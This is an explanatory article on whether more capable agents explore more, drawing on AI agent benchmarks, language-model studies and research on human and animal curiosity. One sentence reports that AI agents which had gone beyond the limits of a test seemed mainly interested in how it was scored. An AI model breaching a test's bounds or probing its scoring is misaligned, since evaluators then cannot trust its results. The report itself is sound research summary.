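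The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to get near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that had found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption, and add that all asymptotically optimal agents known at the time would try everything even without this assumption. They proved a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to become optimal on average over time. These agents are certain to run into a danger only if they keep getting chances to do so at a steady rate.

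The theorem strictly shows only that any given event either happens or stops being something the agent could readily bring about. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it became unable to destroy itself. That is plausible, but the proof doesn't depend on it, and an agent that had somehow made itself permanently safe would satisfy the theorem too. The theorem also doesn't show how long either outcome would take.

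An agent can be highly intelligent without the guarantee. One author of the paper recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never settle the question, but he didn't jump. AIXI, the theoretical agent that plans perfectly from its beliefs, can also leave questions open. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler planner that has two buttons. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. The planner should try the uncertain button at the start, because this raises its average discounted reward from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If it tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the button will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try would then be worth less than 0.46, which is below the 0.5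 from the other button, so the planner never presses it again.

Here the planner risks only a little reward. If pressing the button might also destroy the planner, it would have a reason to stop sooner or never start. A better planner may therefore explore less than a reckless one and avoid some of the things it knows least about.

An agent can learn about dangerous things more safely by watching a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. When it expects to gain enough information, it hands control to a mentor and watches. They proved that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for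 help on about 7% of steps and did better than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But Mentee can still walk into a trap while acting on mistaken beliefs, and the method requires a mentor that already knows what to avoid.

### What knowledge costs to keep

Keeping a fact is usually much cheaper than finding it out. In 2025, Amazon's list price for ordinary cloud storage was about $23 per terabyte per month, and its slowest archive cost about $1. A terabyte holds the plain text of roughly a million books, so a year in the archive cost about a thousandth of a cent per book. Those prices include upkeep, such as electricity and replacing worn-out drives. Retrieving a terabyte from the archive cost about $20 extra and could take 12 hours.

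Working out which record is relevant can be harder than retrieving it. If an agent knows exactly what to look up, a larger store makes little difference, because doubling the number of records in a sorted index adds only one step to the search. Searching a trillion records takes about 40 steps. But often an agent doesn't know which of its records bear on a problem. If its test for relevance wrongly accepts one record in a million, it will turn up about one useless record in a store of a million, and about a million in a store of a trillion. An agent that keeps everything therefore needs better judgement about relevance as its store grows.

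Knowledge stored in a neural network takes up space that the network could use for something else. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained language models on random strings of bits, which a model can reproduce only by memorising because they contain no patterns. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (a number that training adjusts). At that rate, a model with a billion parameters can hold about 450 megabytes, although the parameters themselves take up two gigabytes at 16 bits each. Models trained on ordinary text memorised it until they were full, then memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns.

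Physics sets a far lower minimum, which applies to erasing information. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy as heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules. Erasing a terabyte would release at least 23 billionths of a joule, which is too little to affect anyone's decision to delete a file. The limit doesn't apply to storing a bit, and a printed book can sit on a shelf for a century without using any power.

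Some memories do waste energy while a system holds them. In *Thermodynamics of Prediction* (2012), Susanne Still and colleagues studied physical systems that respond to a changing signal, so that the system's state carries some memory of it. They found that each time the signal changes, the average energy wasted is

$$W = kT\ln 2\,\big(I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}}\big)$$

where $I_{\text{mem}}$ is the number of bits that the system's state carries about the current signal, and $I_{\text{pred}}$ is the number it carries about the next one. If a system holds 1 bit about the present signal and 0.25 of a bit about the next, it wastes 0.75 × $2.9\times10^{-21}$, or about $2.2\times10^{-21}$ joules. An efficient system of this kind would remember only what helps it predict. The result applies to memories that stay physically connected to the signal, such as molecular sensors in a cell. It gives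 no reason to throw away a file in an archive, and the amounts of energy are as tiny as Landauer's.

### When forgetting pays

An agent should forget a record if keeping it costs more than it is likely to save. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent will need the record this year, $v$ how much better it would then do with the record than without it, $c$ the cost of finding the same thing out again, and $r$ the cost of retrieving the record. If keeping it for the year costs $k$, forgetting pays when

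$$q\,\big(\min(v,c) - r\big) < k$$

The formula uses the smaller of $v$ and $c$ because an agent that can replace a record never loses more than the cost of replacing it.

Suppose a terabyte of data costs $12 a year to keep and $20 to retrieve, and there is a 1% chance each year that an agent will need it. If the data would then be worth $5,000 and couldn't be replaced, keeping it is worth about $50 a year, so the agent should keep it. If the agent could download the data again for $100, keeping its own copy is worth only 80 cents a year, so it should delete it. An agent that keeps a record can decide again next year, but it can't recover the only copy after deleting it. It should therefore delete a unique record only if it also expects the record not to be worth keeping in later years.

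Deciding what to forget also has a cost. If the terabyte holds a million documents and judging each one takes a cent's worth of work, sorting them costs $10,000, enough to store them all for more than 800 years. When storage is this cheap, keeping a whole collection tends to cost less than sorting it. Forgetting is more likely to be worthwhile when $k$ includes something scarcer than disk space, such as room in a neural network or attention spent on irrelevant records. It can also be worthwhile when a record is dangerous to have, like a list of passwords that a thief might copy.

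Greater ability can reduce $k$ and $r$ by making storage and search easier, which favours keeping more. It can also reduce $c$, because a more capable agent can rederive what it once had to write down, and this favours keeping less. Engineers kept printed tables of logarithms until calculators could produce any entry instantly. But even a very capable agent can't work out what someone said at breakfast on a particular day in 1850 if no trace of it survives.

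## Whether more capable language models explore more

Greater ability can give an agent reasons to explore both more and less, and only experiments can show whether it explores more overall. Language models are good subjects for these experiments because developers have released many models with very different abilities. In most of the experiments, the model works as an agent. It chooses an action, a program passes that action to an environment, such as a game or a command line, and the program returns the result to the model as text.

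Researchers first tested language models on small games, such as choosing among a row of levers. The models often did poorly. *Large language models think too fast to explore effectively*, a 2025 paper, reported one such result. These studies tested models that are now far behind the best ones, so they provide little evidence about current systems.

### Agents told to explore

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in three text worlds. In ALFWorld, the agent moves around a house and handles objects. In ScienceWorld, it can carry out simple experiments, and in TextCraft, it gathers materials and works out how to combine them. The researchers gave each agent no task except to explore, and let it take up to 100 steps or stop sooner.

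To score the agents, the researchers used the game software's records to list each world's checkpoints: its places, its important objects and the actions an agent can take there, such as opening a drawer. An agent's coverage is the share of these checkpoints it finds. If a bedroom has 40 checkpoints and the agent finds 10, its coverage is 25%.

Each agent then wrote a summary of what it had learned. Ye and colleagues gave the summary to Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and measured how much the summary changed that model's success at tasks in the same world. Because Qwen3-4B did the tasks every time, any difference came from the quality of the exploration.

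| Explorer | Average steps taken | Checkpoints found | Change in later task success (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

The more capable models found far more, mainly because they explored more efficiently. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, found more than Llama in a little over half as many steps. In ScienceWorld, Llama and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both used about 98 steps, but Llama found 34% of the checkpoints and Opus found 89%. Opus explored both the longest and the most efficiently.

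The small models' summaries did slightly more harm than good. Ye and colleagues think shallow or repetitive exploration produces notes that distract the agent using them. In a separate test in ALFWorld, even their best-trained small explorer lowered the other agent's success when the explorer had only ten steps to look around. Exploring a little can therefore be worse than not exploring at all, even when the steps carry no penalty.

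Five models from four developers is a small sample, and the models differ in size, age and training as well as in general ability. Following an instruction for 100 steps is also a separate skill that has little to do with curiosity. Still, the gap between 31% and 90% is too large to dismiss, and it is in the direction the scaling claim predicts.

### How training on tasks changes exploration

Ye and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models with reinforcement learning that rewarded them only for finishing tasks in these worlds. The models became much better at the tasks, with Qwen3-4B's average success rate rising from 23.4% to 73.9%. But its coverage when told to explore fell from 28.5% to 18.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. So although more capable models had higher coverage, each Qwen model's coverage fell as training made it better at the tasks.

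Qwen2.5-7B's lower coverage seems to come mostly from stopping early, since it now took 9 steps on average instead of 50. Ye and colleagues describe one task-trained agent in a bedroom with a bed, a table and four drawers. It ended the session after looking around once, then wrote in its summary that it needed to explore to learn more. This looks more like a change in the agent's tendencies than in its abilities. By contrast, Qwen3-4B took nearly twice as many steps in ALFWorld as before and found slightly less.

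Training on tasks doesn't have to discourage exploration. Rentschler and Roberts found that it produces exploration when early discoveries stay useful, but an agent that practises in familiar worlds has little left to discover. Anthropic presumably trained Opus 4.5 on many tasks, and it explored better than any other model in the study. Perhaps models learn to explore first when they train on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, and learn to skip exploring when the range is narrow.

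*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) describes a related limit, which is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already produces at least occasionally. On one set of programming problems, the starting model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. After the best standard training method, it solved 64% at the first attempt, but training couldn't get it past the original 69% because it never solved the remaining problems and so had no successes to learn from.

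Making a model's actions more random doesn't help it explore much. An agent that operates a phone, for example, may only tap different spots on the same button. Szot and colleagues instead had the model write a short strategy before acting, and made its choice of strategy more random than its choice of actions. They also sometimes showed it an earlier strategy that had failed and told it to find a different one. This raised its success rate to 73%. Because the researchers induced the extra exploration during training, the result doesn't show that the trained agent would explore on its own.

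Ye and colleagues added exploration to training more directly. They alternated between rewarding the model for finishing a task and giving it no task but rewarding it for coverage, which is an exploration bonus. With five task attempts for every exploration session, Qwen3-4B's success rate reached 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone.

The difference was larger when each agent could explore a world before receiving its task. The agent trained on both exploration and tasks then succeeded 79.5% of the time, while the one trained only on tasks gained nothing from exploring first and succeeded 73.5% of the time. Training that rewarded only exploration also helped, about doubling Qwen3-4B's success rate to 48.7%.

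Too much exploration practice lowered task success. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B succeeded 84.6% of the time after training on tasks alone and 90.5% with one exploration session for every five task attempts. With ten exploration sessions for every task attempt, its success rate was only 60.9%.

The exploration reward seems to have taught the agents to respond to their mistakes. One agent trained only on tasks had to cool a mug in a fridge. It gave the same command five times in a row without walking over to the fridge, then ran out of steps. Ye and colleagues compared failed attempts and found that agents trained only on tasks never recovered from an error and sought information in 1% of their actions. Agents that had also practised exploring had a recovery rate of 20.1% and sought information in 7.5% of their actions.

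### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, released a more demanding test of exploration in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply what it learns to later levels. At least two people without special training have solved every game. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a player that wins by trying everything scores badly.

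Strong models did extremely badly at first, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examined 160 recorded games. The models usually identified what their actions did, but they couldn't turn those observations into a correct theory of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one control turned a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should use both to copy a pattern shown in the corner.

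Winning a level could even hurt a model's later play. Opus 4.7 misunderstood what a click did in another game but still finished the first level in 37 actions, because the mistake did not matter there. It kept its wrong theory on the next level and never recovered.

GPT-5.5 failed in a different way. It generated a wider range of ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In a game based on mirror images, it identified the mirroring, then went back to suggesting that the game might be like Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

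Some of the failures had more to do with memory. The harness, the program that connects a model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the reasoning was kept and old material was summarised instead of deleted. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

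OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but its explanation is plausible. An agent that forgets why it tried something has to investigate it again, so someone who sees only its moves could conclude that it is bad at exploring when the problem is its memory.

The next large improvement came in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. On this harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

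Memory also affected how much Astra gained from longer reasoning. On the Standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum, but with reasoning switched off it scored 35.2%, higher than at the low setting. On the Provider Adapter harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that an AI able to solve the games might still need many more actions than a person. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the ordinary members of the public who completed it, so a puzzle expert might have used fewer.

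An action count isn't a pure measure of exploration, because it includes the moves used to carry out a solution as well as those used to find it. It also leaves out thinking. Astra could reason at length between moves, and it wrote itself compact notes on where things were and what each control did. Reasoning about what it had already seen may have replaced some of the trial and error that a person would do in the game. Even so, the better explorer needed less interaction with the game to understand it.

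Opus 4.5, by contrast, explored for longer than the weaker models in Ye and colleagues' test. Exploring was the whole task in that test and extra steps carried no penalty, so a good explorer had reason to continue while there was anything left to find. In ARC-AGI-3, further exploration is pointless once the player understands the rules. More capable agents were more efficient in both tests, but how much they explored depended on what they were exploring for.

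Astra is no longer the newest model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index of ability, but the ranking doesn't show how either model explores.

### Information an agent wasn't looking for

Ye and colleagues told each model that it was a curious agent whose goal was to understand its environment fully. ARC-AGI-3 includes no such instruction, but nobody can win its games without investigating them. Both tests therefore measure how well models can explore, not how inclined they are to explore when they don't have to.

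Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring propensity in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They gave agents ordinary computing tasks and left the complete solution where the agents were likely to come across it, without telling them to look for it. They then recorded how often an agent saw that the solution was there and how often it opened or used it.

The agents often saw the solution without using it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models saw the solution file in 79–81% of runs and used it in 37–50%. The gap was widest in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps, where the help text described a command that returned the complete solution to the task. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b saw this description in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

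An agent might leave such a file alone because it considers using it cheating or suspects a trap. To check, Engländer and colleagues had another language model read what the agents wrote to themselves after seeing the solution. They report that the agents that ignored the solution carried on as if they had never seen it. This makes a deliberate refusal less likely, although a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influences it. The agents could use the solution when they noticed it, since they solved far more tasks when the researchers put it in the instructions.

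An agent doesn't need a curiosity drive to open a file that contains the answer to its task. These results therefore count against a simple version of the emergence claim, that any system good at pursuing goals will also be good at picking up useful information. gpt-oss-120b solved 40–46% of the original tasks, yet it and the other models missed some of the most valuable information available.

More thinking led to more investigation on some tasks. On Terminal-Bench, when gpt-oss-120b had seen the solution, it followed up on it 18% of the time at its low reasoning setting, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld, it almost never used the solution at any setting. These comparisons involve the same model, so they are better evidence than comparisons between developers that a system with more capacity to think will investigate more. But more thinking is only one way a system can become more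 capable.

Other improvements had the opposite effect. When the researchers gave agents a special tool for editing files, the agents solved more programming tasks but became less likely to follow up on a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with such a tool starts editing without first examining its surroundings.

Training could have a similar effect. The researchers trained one copy of a model on AppWorld's own tasks and another on a broader set. The first copy solved more AppWorld tasks at the first attempt, 44.2% against 34.5%, but used the planted solution less often, in 3.7% of runs against 6.3%. With ten attempts at each task, the broadly trained copy solved more, 69.0% against 65.8%, and it tried a wider variety of approaches. The pattern didn't always hold, since a model trained on programming tasks followed up planted solutions to such tasks more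 often than one trained on command-line work.

Telling agents to investigate every file they found made them use the planted solutions more and succeed more often. The instruction that worked best with the solutions in place also worked best on the original Terminal-Bench, which had none. Even under the best conditions, agents ignored what they had found in most runs. The researchers tried three ways of training the habit into a model, and none worked. They didn't test the strongest models available, so the habit may appear by itself in more capable models.

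Agents sometimes look into things nobody asked them to. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that had gone beyond the limits of a test seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored. Even an agent pursuing only a high score would have reason to find that out.

### Curious questions in conversation

Most people meet language models in conversation, where curiosity would show in the questions a model asks. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, collected such questions from four public sets of conversations. They counted a question as curious if it explored an assumption, an alternative or a gap in someone's understanding. This includes asking users what they are assuming, but not asking whether they want the answer as a table. A language model sorted the questions and agreed with human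 annotators 92% of the time on which were curious.

Curious questions made up between 16.8% and 26.2% of the questions in each set. The share was 23.7% in one set where people had written the assistant's replies, so by this measure the models weren't obviously less curious than people in the same role.

The share of a model's questions that are curious seems to rise with its ability. Excluding text that only looked like a question to the user, 54% of GPT-4's questions were curious, compared with 41% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share was 34% for the larger of two versions of the open model Vicuna and 22% for the smaller.

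Borah and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking. The models had different users, who discussed different subjects at different times. In one set of conversations, 69.5% of the questions models asked after a user made an argument were curious, so the same model will appear more curious with users who like to argue than with users who want help formatting a spreadsheet. None of the models is more recent than GPT-4's generation.

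The rate also doesn't show how often a model asks questions, because it measures only the share of those questions that are curious. A model that asks ten questions in a thousand replies, all of them curious, scores 100%. One that asks 500 questions in a thousand replies, 200 of them curious, scores 40%, although it asks twenty times as many curious questions.

Many of these questions also serve the user's curiosity more than the model's, just as a tutor who asks a student to explain a result usually knows the answer. Borah and colleagues say explicitly that they are describing the models' behaviour, not attributing psychological states to them.

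What users want may also affect how many such questions a model asks. Borah and colleagues showed 50 participants a direct answer, a routine question and a curious question in response to the same message. Participants most often preferred the direct answer, but they more often picked the curious question as the one that made them want to keep thinking about the subject. Training a model on people's immediate preferences could therefore make it ask fewer curious questions, however capable it is.

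### Agents with nothing to do

If a model had a curiosity drive, it might show most clearly when the model had no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models of that year three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the model left itself a private note to read in the next one. It could also save things to a memory and message a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations.

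In seven of the 18 runs, the agents set up projects. One agent studied how ants find food, invented a variation on an algorithm based on ant trails, wrote a program to test it and then checked the code for errors, though it could not run it. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly predicted what it would do first in its next cycle, then planned a better experiment. In the other seven runs, the agents mostly wrote philosophy about their own nature.

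This apparent curiosity may not be spontaneous, because the instructions called the model an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. An agent that followed them would seem curious whether or not it had any inclination to explore. The operator's replies may also have encouraged this behavior. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator said the point was to see what an agent does when it can investigate whatever interests it. Gemini then added a definition of curiosity to its description of itself.

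The agents also had very little to investigate. They couldn't act on anything outside the experiment, so they could only learn something new by asking the operator. Otherwise they could only rearrange what they already knew, for example by writing about ants from memory.

The models' choices didn't clearly follow their ability. GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, started projects in all six of their runs. Anthropic's Opus 4.1, which came out within days of GPT-5, wrote philosophy in all three of its runs. Szeider thinks such patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, and three runs per model are too few to separate those influences.

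Other studies also let models choose their own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models choose goals differently from people when directing their own learning. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes agents that invent their own tasks and leave lasting changes in their environment. It observes that such an agent can appear to choose its own goals even though its makers have set the limits it works within.

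### Curiosity as a trained trait

Developers also train some models to be curious. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had begun training its Claude models to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. If such a model says it loves learning about the world, the statement may only be a result of that training. The model would probably say the same whether training had given it a real drive to find things out or only a habit of describing itself as curious.

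Fairly modest training can change how curious a model appears, so developers partly decide how curious their models seem and about what. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compared models' questions with questions that people in different countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. The models' curiosity was closer to that of people in Western countries than to that of people elsewhere. Further training on curiosity reduced the gap between models and people by up to half.

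This also complicates comparisons between models. Opus 4.5 may have explored Ye and colleagues' worlds so thoroughly because it is very capable, because Anthropic had encouraged it to be curious, or both. If the companies with the most capable models are also the ones that work hardest on their models' personalities, curiosity will appear to grow with intelligence even if intelligence has no effect on it.

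Engländer and colleagues point out a practical obstacle to testing the same model before and after its developer shapes its character. A model that has only learned to predict text can't yet work as an agent, so it can't take a test that requires acting as one. By the time it can, it has already been through much of the training whose effects the test is meant to exclude.

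## Curiosity and intelligence in people and other animals

Companies don't train people or other animals to seem curious, so the link between curiosity and intelligence might be easier to see in them than in language models. They also give the claim that curiosity grows with intelligence much of its appeal, since bright children ask a lot of questions and an ape will take apart an object that a lizard ignores.

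### How closely the two go together in adults

Psychologists usually measure curiosity by asking people about themselves, and then compare the answers with scores on intelligence tests. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) pooled 272 studies with 162,636 participants. The traits it examined include openness to experience, which covers an interest in ideas, art, feelings and unfamiliar activities. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) gives a separate figure for curiosity. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* (Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues, 2025) examined need for cognition, which is the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking, and a very similar trait called typical intellectual engagement. People with a high need for cognition agree with statements like "I would prefer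 complex to simple problems".

In the table, the figures for curiosity and variety come from Stanek and Ones, the figure for need for cognition from Schweitzer and colleagues, and the rest from Anglim and colleagues.

| What people say about themselves | Correlation with general intelligence | Number of people |
|---|---:|---:|
| They like ideas | 0.25 | 33,135 |
| They enjoy hard thinking (need for cognition or intellectual engagement) | 0.23 | 8,479 |
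| They are open to experience in general | 0.17 | 112,737 |
| They are curious | 0.14 | 9,400 |
| They like trying new activities | 0.07 | 32,731 |
| They like variety | 0.03 | 26,897 |
| They like excitement | −0.01 | 31,260 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Need for cognition has a correlation of 0.23 with intelligence, so the two share about 5% of their variation. Curiosity and intelligence share only 2%. If need for cognition and intelligence both follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two random people will also have the higher need for cognition about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated.

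Intelligence also seems to be linked mostly to curiosity about ideas. People who do well on intelligence tests say they like ideas more than other people do, but they hardly differ in how much they like variety or excitement. So if intelligence makes people more curious, it seems to mainly increase their interest in thinking, rather than the range of things they want to try.

These figures probably understate the link, because neither questionnaires nor tests are perfectly reliable. Stanek and Ones estimate that perfect measurement would raise the correlation from 0.14 to 0.17 for curiosity and from 0.31 to 0.40 for a liking for ideas. Even a correlation of 0.40 would account for only 16% of the variation. The correlation also depends on the test. Anglim and colleagues found that openness correlated at 0.27 with scores on the Wechsler, a long test with many different tasks, but at only 0.11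 with scores on the Wonderlic, a short test popular with employers.

A bigger problem is that the questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of themselves. In studies where little depended on the answers, openness had a correlation of 0.18 with intelligence. In studies where a lot depended on them, typically because the participants were applying for jobs, the correlation was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Job applicants have a reason to say they love new ideas. Even someone who honestly reports enjoying complex problems might enjoy being good at them and have no particular wish to know the answers, so the questionnaires provide little evidence about whether intelligence brings a love of knowledge for its own sake.

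The evidence on curiosity under that name is also limited. The figure of 0.14 comes from 12 studies, and Stanek and Ones estimate that the corrected correlation is between 0.01 and 0.33 in most groups of people. They found only four studies relating curiosity to fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems), and the range there is −0.32 to 0.62.

Anglim and colleagues also tested whether the relationship between personality and intelligence is nonlinear, and found little evidence that it is. Nothing in their data suggests that curiosity rises more steeply among the most intelligent people.

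### Which way the causation runs

The scaling claim depends on intelligence producing curiosity. The causation could just as well run the other way, since a curious person practises thinking and picks up knowledge. The psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed something like this in his investment theory. People invest their fluid intelligence in learning, and their interests affect where they invest it. The result is crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills they have built up.

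If Cattell was right, curiosity should be more closely linked to knowledge than to reasoning, and in some studies it is. Von Stumm and Ackerman (2013), in *Investment and intellect*, pooled 112 studies of 60,097 people and found an average correlation of 0.30, with correlations for individual traits ranging from 0 to 0.58. They counted school grades and general knowledge as well as test scores, which may be why their average is higher than most of the figures in the table. Schweitzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 for crystallised intelligence and 0.18 for fluid. But in Anglim and colleagues' data, a liking for ideas was about equally linked to crystallised and fluid intelligence (0.27 and 0.25). The traits with a clearly stronger link to knowledge were an interest in art and feelings and a willingness to question accepted values, which is not quite what the theory predicts.

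Researchers can study which comes first by following children as they grow up. In *Stimulation Seeking and Intelligence* (2002), Adrian Raine and colleagues followed 1,795 children in Mauritius. When the children were 3, observers recorded how much each one explored, played with other children and talked to an adult. At 11, the children took intelligence tests. Those who had sought the most stimulation at 3 scored 12 points higher on average than those who had sought the least, and they read better.

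The twelve-point gap is consistent with a correlation of 0.2 or so, because comparing the two ends of a group makes a modest link look large. With a correlation of 0.25, the top and bottom sixths of a population would differ by about 11 IQ points.

Raine and colleagues suggest that children who seek stimulation create a richer environment for themselves, which helps their minds develop. Their results fit that explanation but don't rule out others. The same genes might make a child both adventurous and clever. Talking to an adult was part of the measure of stimulation-seeking, so children whose language was already ahead may have scored higher. Even if the researchers' explanation is right, it doesn't help the scaling claim much, because it makes curiosity a cause of intelligence.

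Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, tested 341 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 twice, a year apart. Pupils who started with higher fluid intelligence gained more in need for cognition over the year, and pupils who started with a higher need for cognition gained more in fluid intelligence. Neither starting score predicted growth in crystallised intelligence.

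There is some direct evidence that intelligence increases curiosity, plausibly because people come to like what they are good at. But this evidence comes from one study over one year, and an unmeasured factor, such as a good teacher, could have increased both. Scherrer and colleagues also reviewed eight earlier studies that followed young people over time and found them largely inconclusive. Most of those that tested whether fluid intelligence predicted later changes in traits like curiosity found no clear effect.

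### Why children explore more than adults

Intelligence tests usually score people against others of their own age, so we can infer little from these correlations about how curiosity changes as a child's abilities grow. Children become much better at reasoning and planning as they get older, so if exploration simply increased with ability, adults should explore the most.

Curiosity and intelligence don't grow together, at least in games designed to measure curiosity. In *Developmental Changes in Exploration Resemble Stochastic Optimization* (2023), Anna Giron and colleagues analysed the choices of 281 people aged 5 to 55. Each player saw a grid of 64 squares with hidden rewards and had 25 choices to collect as much as possible. Neighbouring squares had similar rewards, so a high reward suggested that there were others nearby.

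The researchers fitted a model to each player's choices. Its three settings were how far the player assumed a reward would carry over to nearby squares, how strongly the player favoured squares they knew little about, which works like an exploration bonus, and how random the choices were. Younger children generalised less from each reward, were drawn more strongly to unknown squares and chose more randomly. All three settings changed quickly during childhood and levelled off in adulthood, by which time players were earning more.

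Giron and colleagues compare this to computer programs that search for a good solution by making large, fairly random changes at first and smaller ones later. They ran several such programs on the model's settings, and none reliably found better settings than the ones adults used.

So as people grew more competent, they explored less and got more out of each choice. This counts against the scaling claim if "more curious" means exploring a larger share of the time, but supports it if it means exploring more efficiently. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence, because a forty-year-old differs from a six-year-old in many other ways. The 64-square game also doesn't measure how much someone wants to learn about a subject, such as dinosaurs.

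The psychologist Alison Gopnik offers an explanation in *Childhood as a Solution to Explore–Exploit Tensions* (2020). Human childhood is unusually long, and adults feed and protect children during it. Children can therefore try many things that don't work, with little harm, before they have to make a living from what they have learned. They also have the most time ahead of them to use it. Every player in Giron and colleagues' game had the same number of choices left, so a longer game ahead can't be why children explored more. They seem to bring to the game a general tendency to explore that suits childhood as a whole.

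Gopnik thinks children also search more widely among possible explanations. In one series of experiments she describes, people had to work out which blocks made a machine light up. When the evidence pointed to an unusual rule, that the machine needed two particular blocks at once, preschoolers were more likely than adults to find it. The adults, who had more experience, tended to assume that a single block was enough. That assumption is usually right and saves time, but here it led them to miss the answer.

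### What makes an animal explore

The classic comparison across species seems to support the claim that curiosity grows with intelligence. In *Curiosity in Zoo Animals* (1966), Stephen Glickman and Richard Sroges gave unfamiliar objects, such as wooden blocks and lengths of chain, to about 200 animals from more than 100 species. Primates and carnivores reacted the most, rodents less, and reptiles hardly at all.

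But the test favours animals that investigate things by handling or chewing them. A monkey can pull and rattle a length of chain, while a snake can do little except smell it. The groups also differ in many ways besides intelligence, including how they get food and how much risk they face from predators.

Comparing more closely related species removes some of these differences. In *The Significance of Ecological Factors for Exploration and Neophobia in Parrots* (2002), Claudia Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues tested 61 parrot species with unfamiliar objects. How readily the birds explored depended partly on their species' habitat and diet. Species from islands or from complex habitats, such as forest edges, tended to explore more. Species that ate mainly seeds tended to explore less than those that ate foods such as buds or nuts.

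Diet would matter because a bird whose food is scattered, seasonal or hard to open gains from checking unfamiliar things, some of which will turn out to be edible. A koala, which eats almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves, has much less to gain. Safety matters too, since many islands have few predators and a bird there can look closely at something strange without much risk. The parrots therefore lend some support to the emergence claim, in that animals seek more information where it is more useful or less dangerous to get. The parrots needn't have worked this out, because each species could have evolved a drive of about the right strength.

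### The same ape in a forest and in a zoo

Species differ in both brains and habitats, so the most informative comparison is within one species. In *Contrasting Responses to Novelty by Wild and Captive Orangutans* (2015), Sofia Forss and colleagues put unfamiliar objects on platforms in the forest canopy and filmed the orangutans' responses with motion-triggered cameras. Wild orangutans mostly kept away from the objects, even when they had months to get used to them. Zoo orangutans generally went straight up to such objects and explored them.

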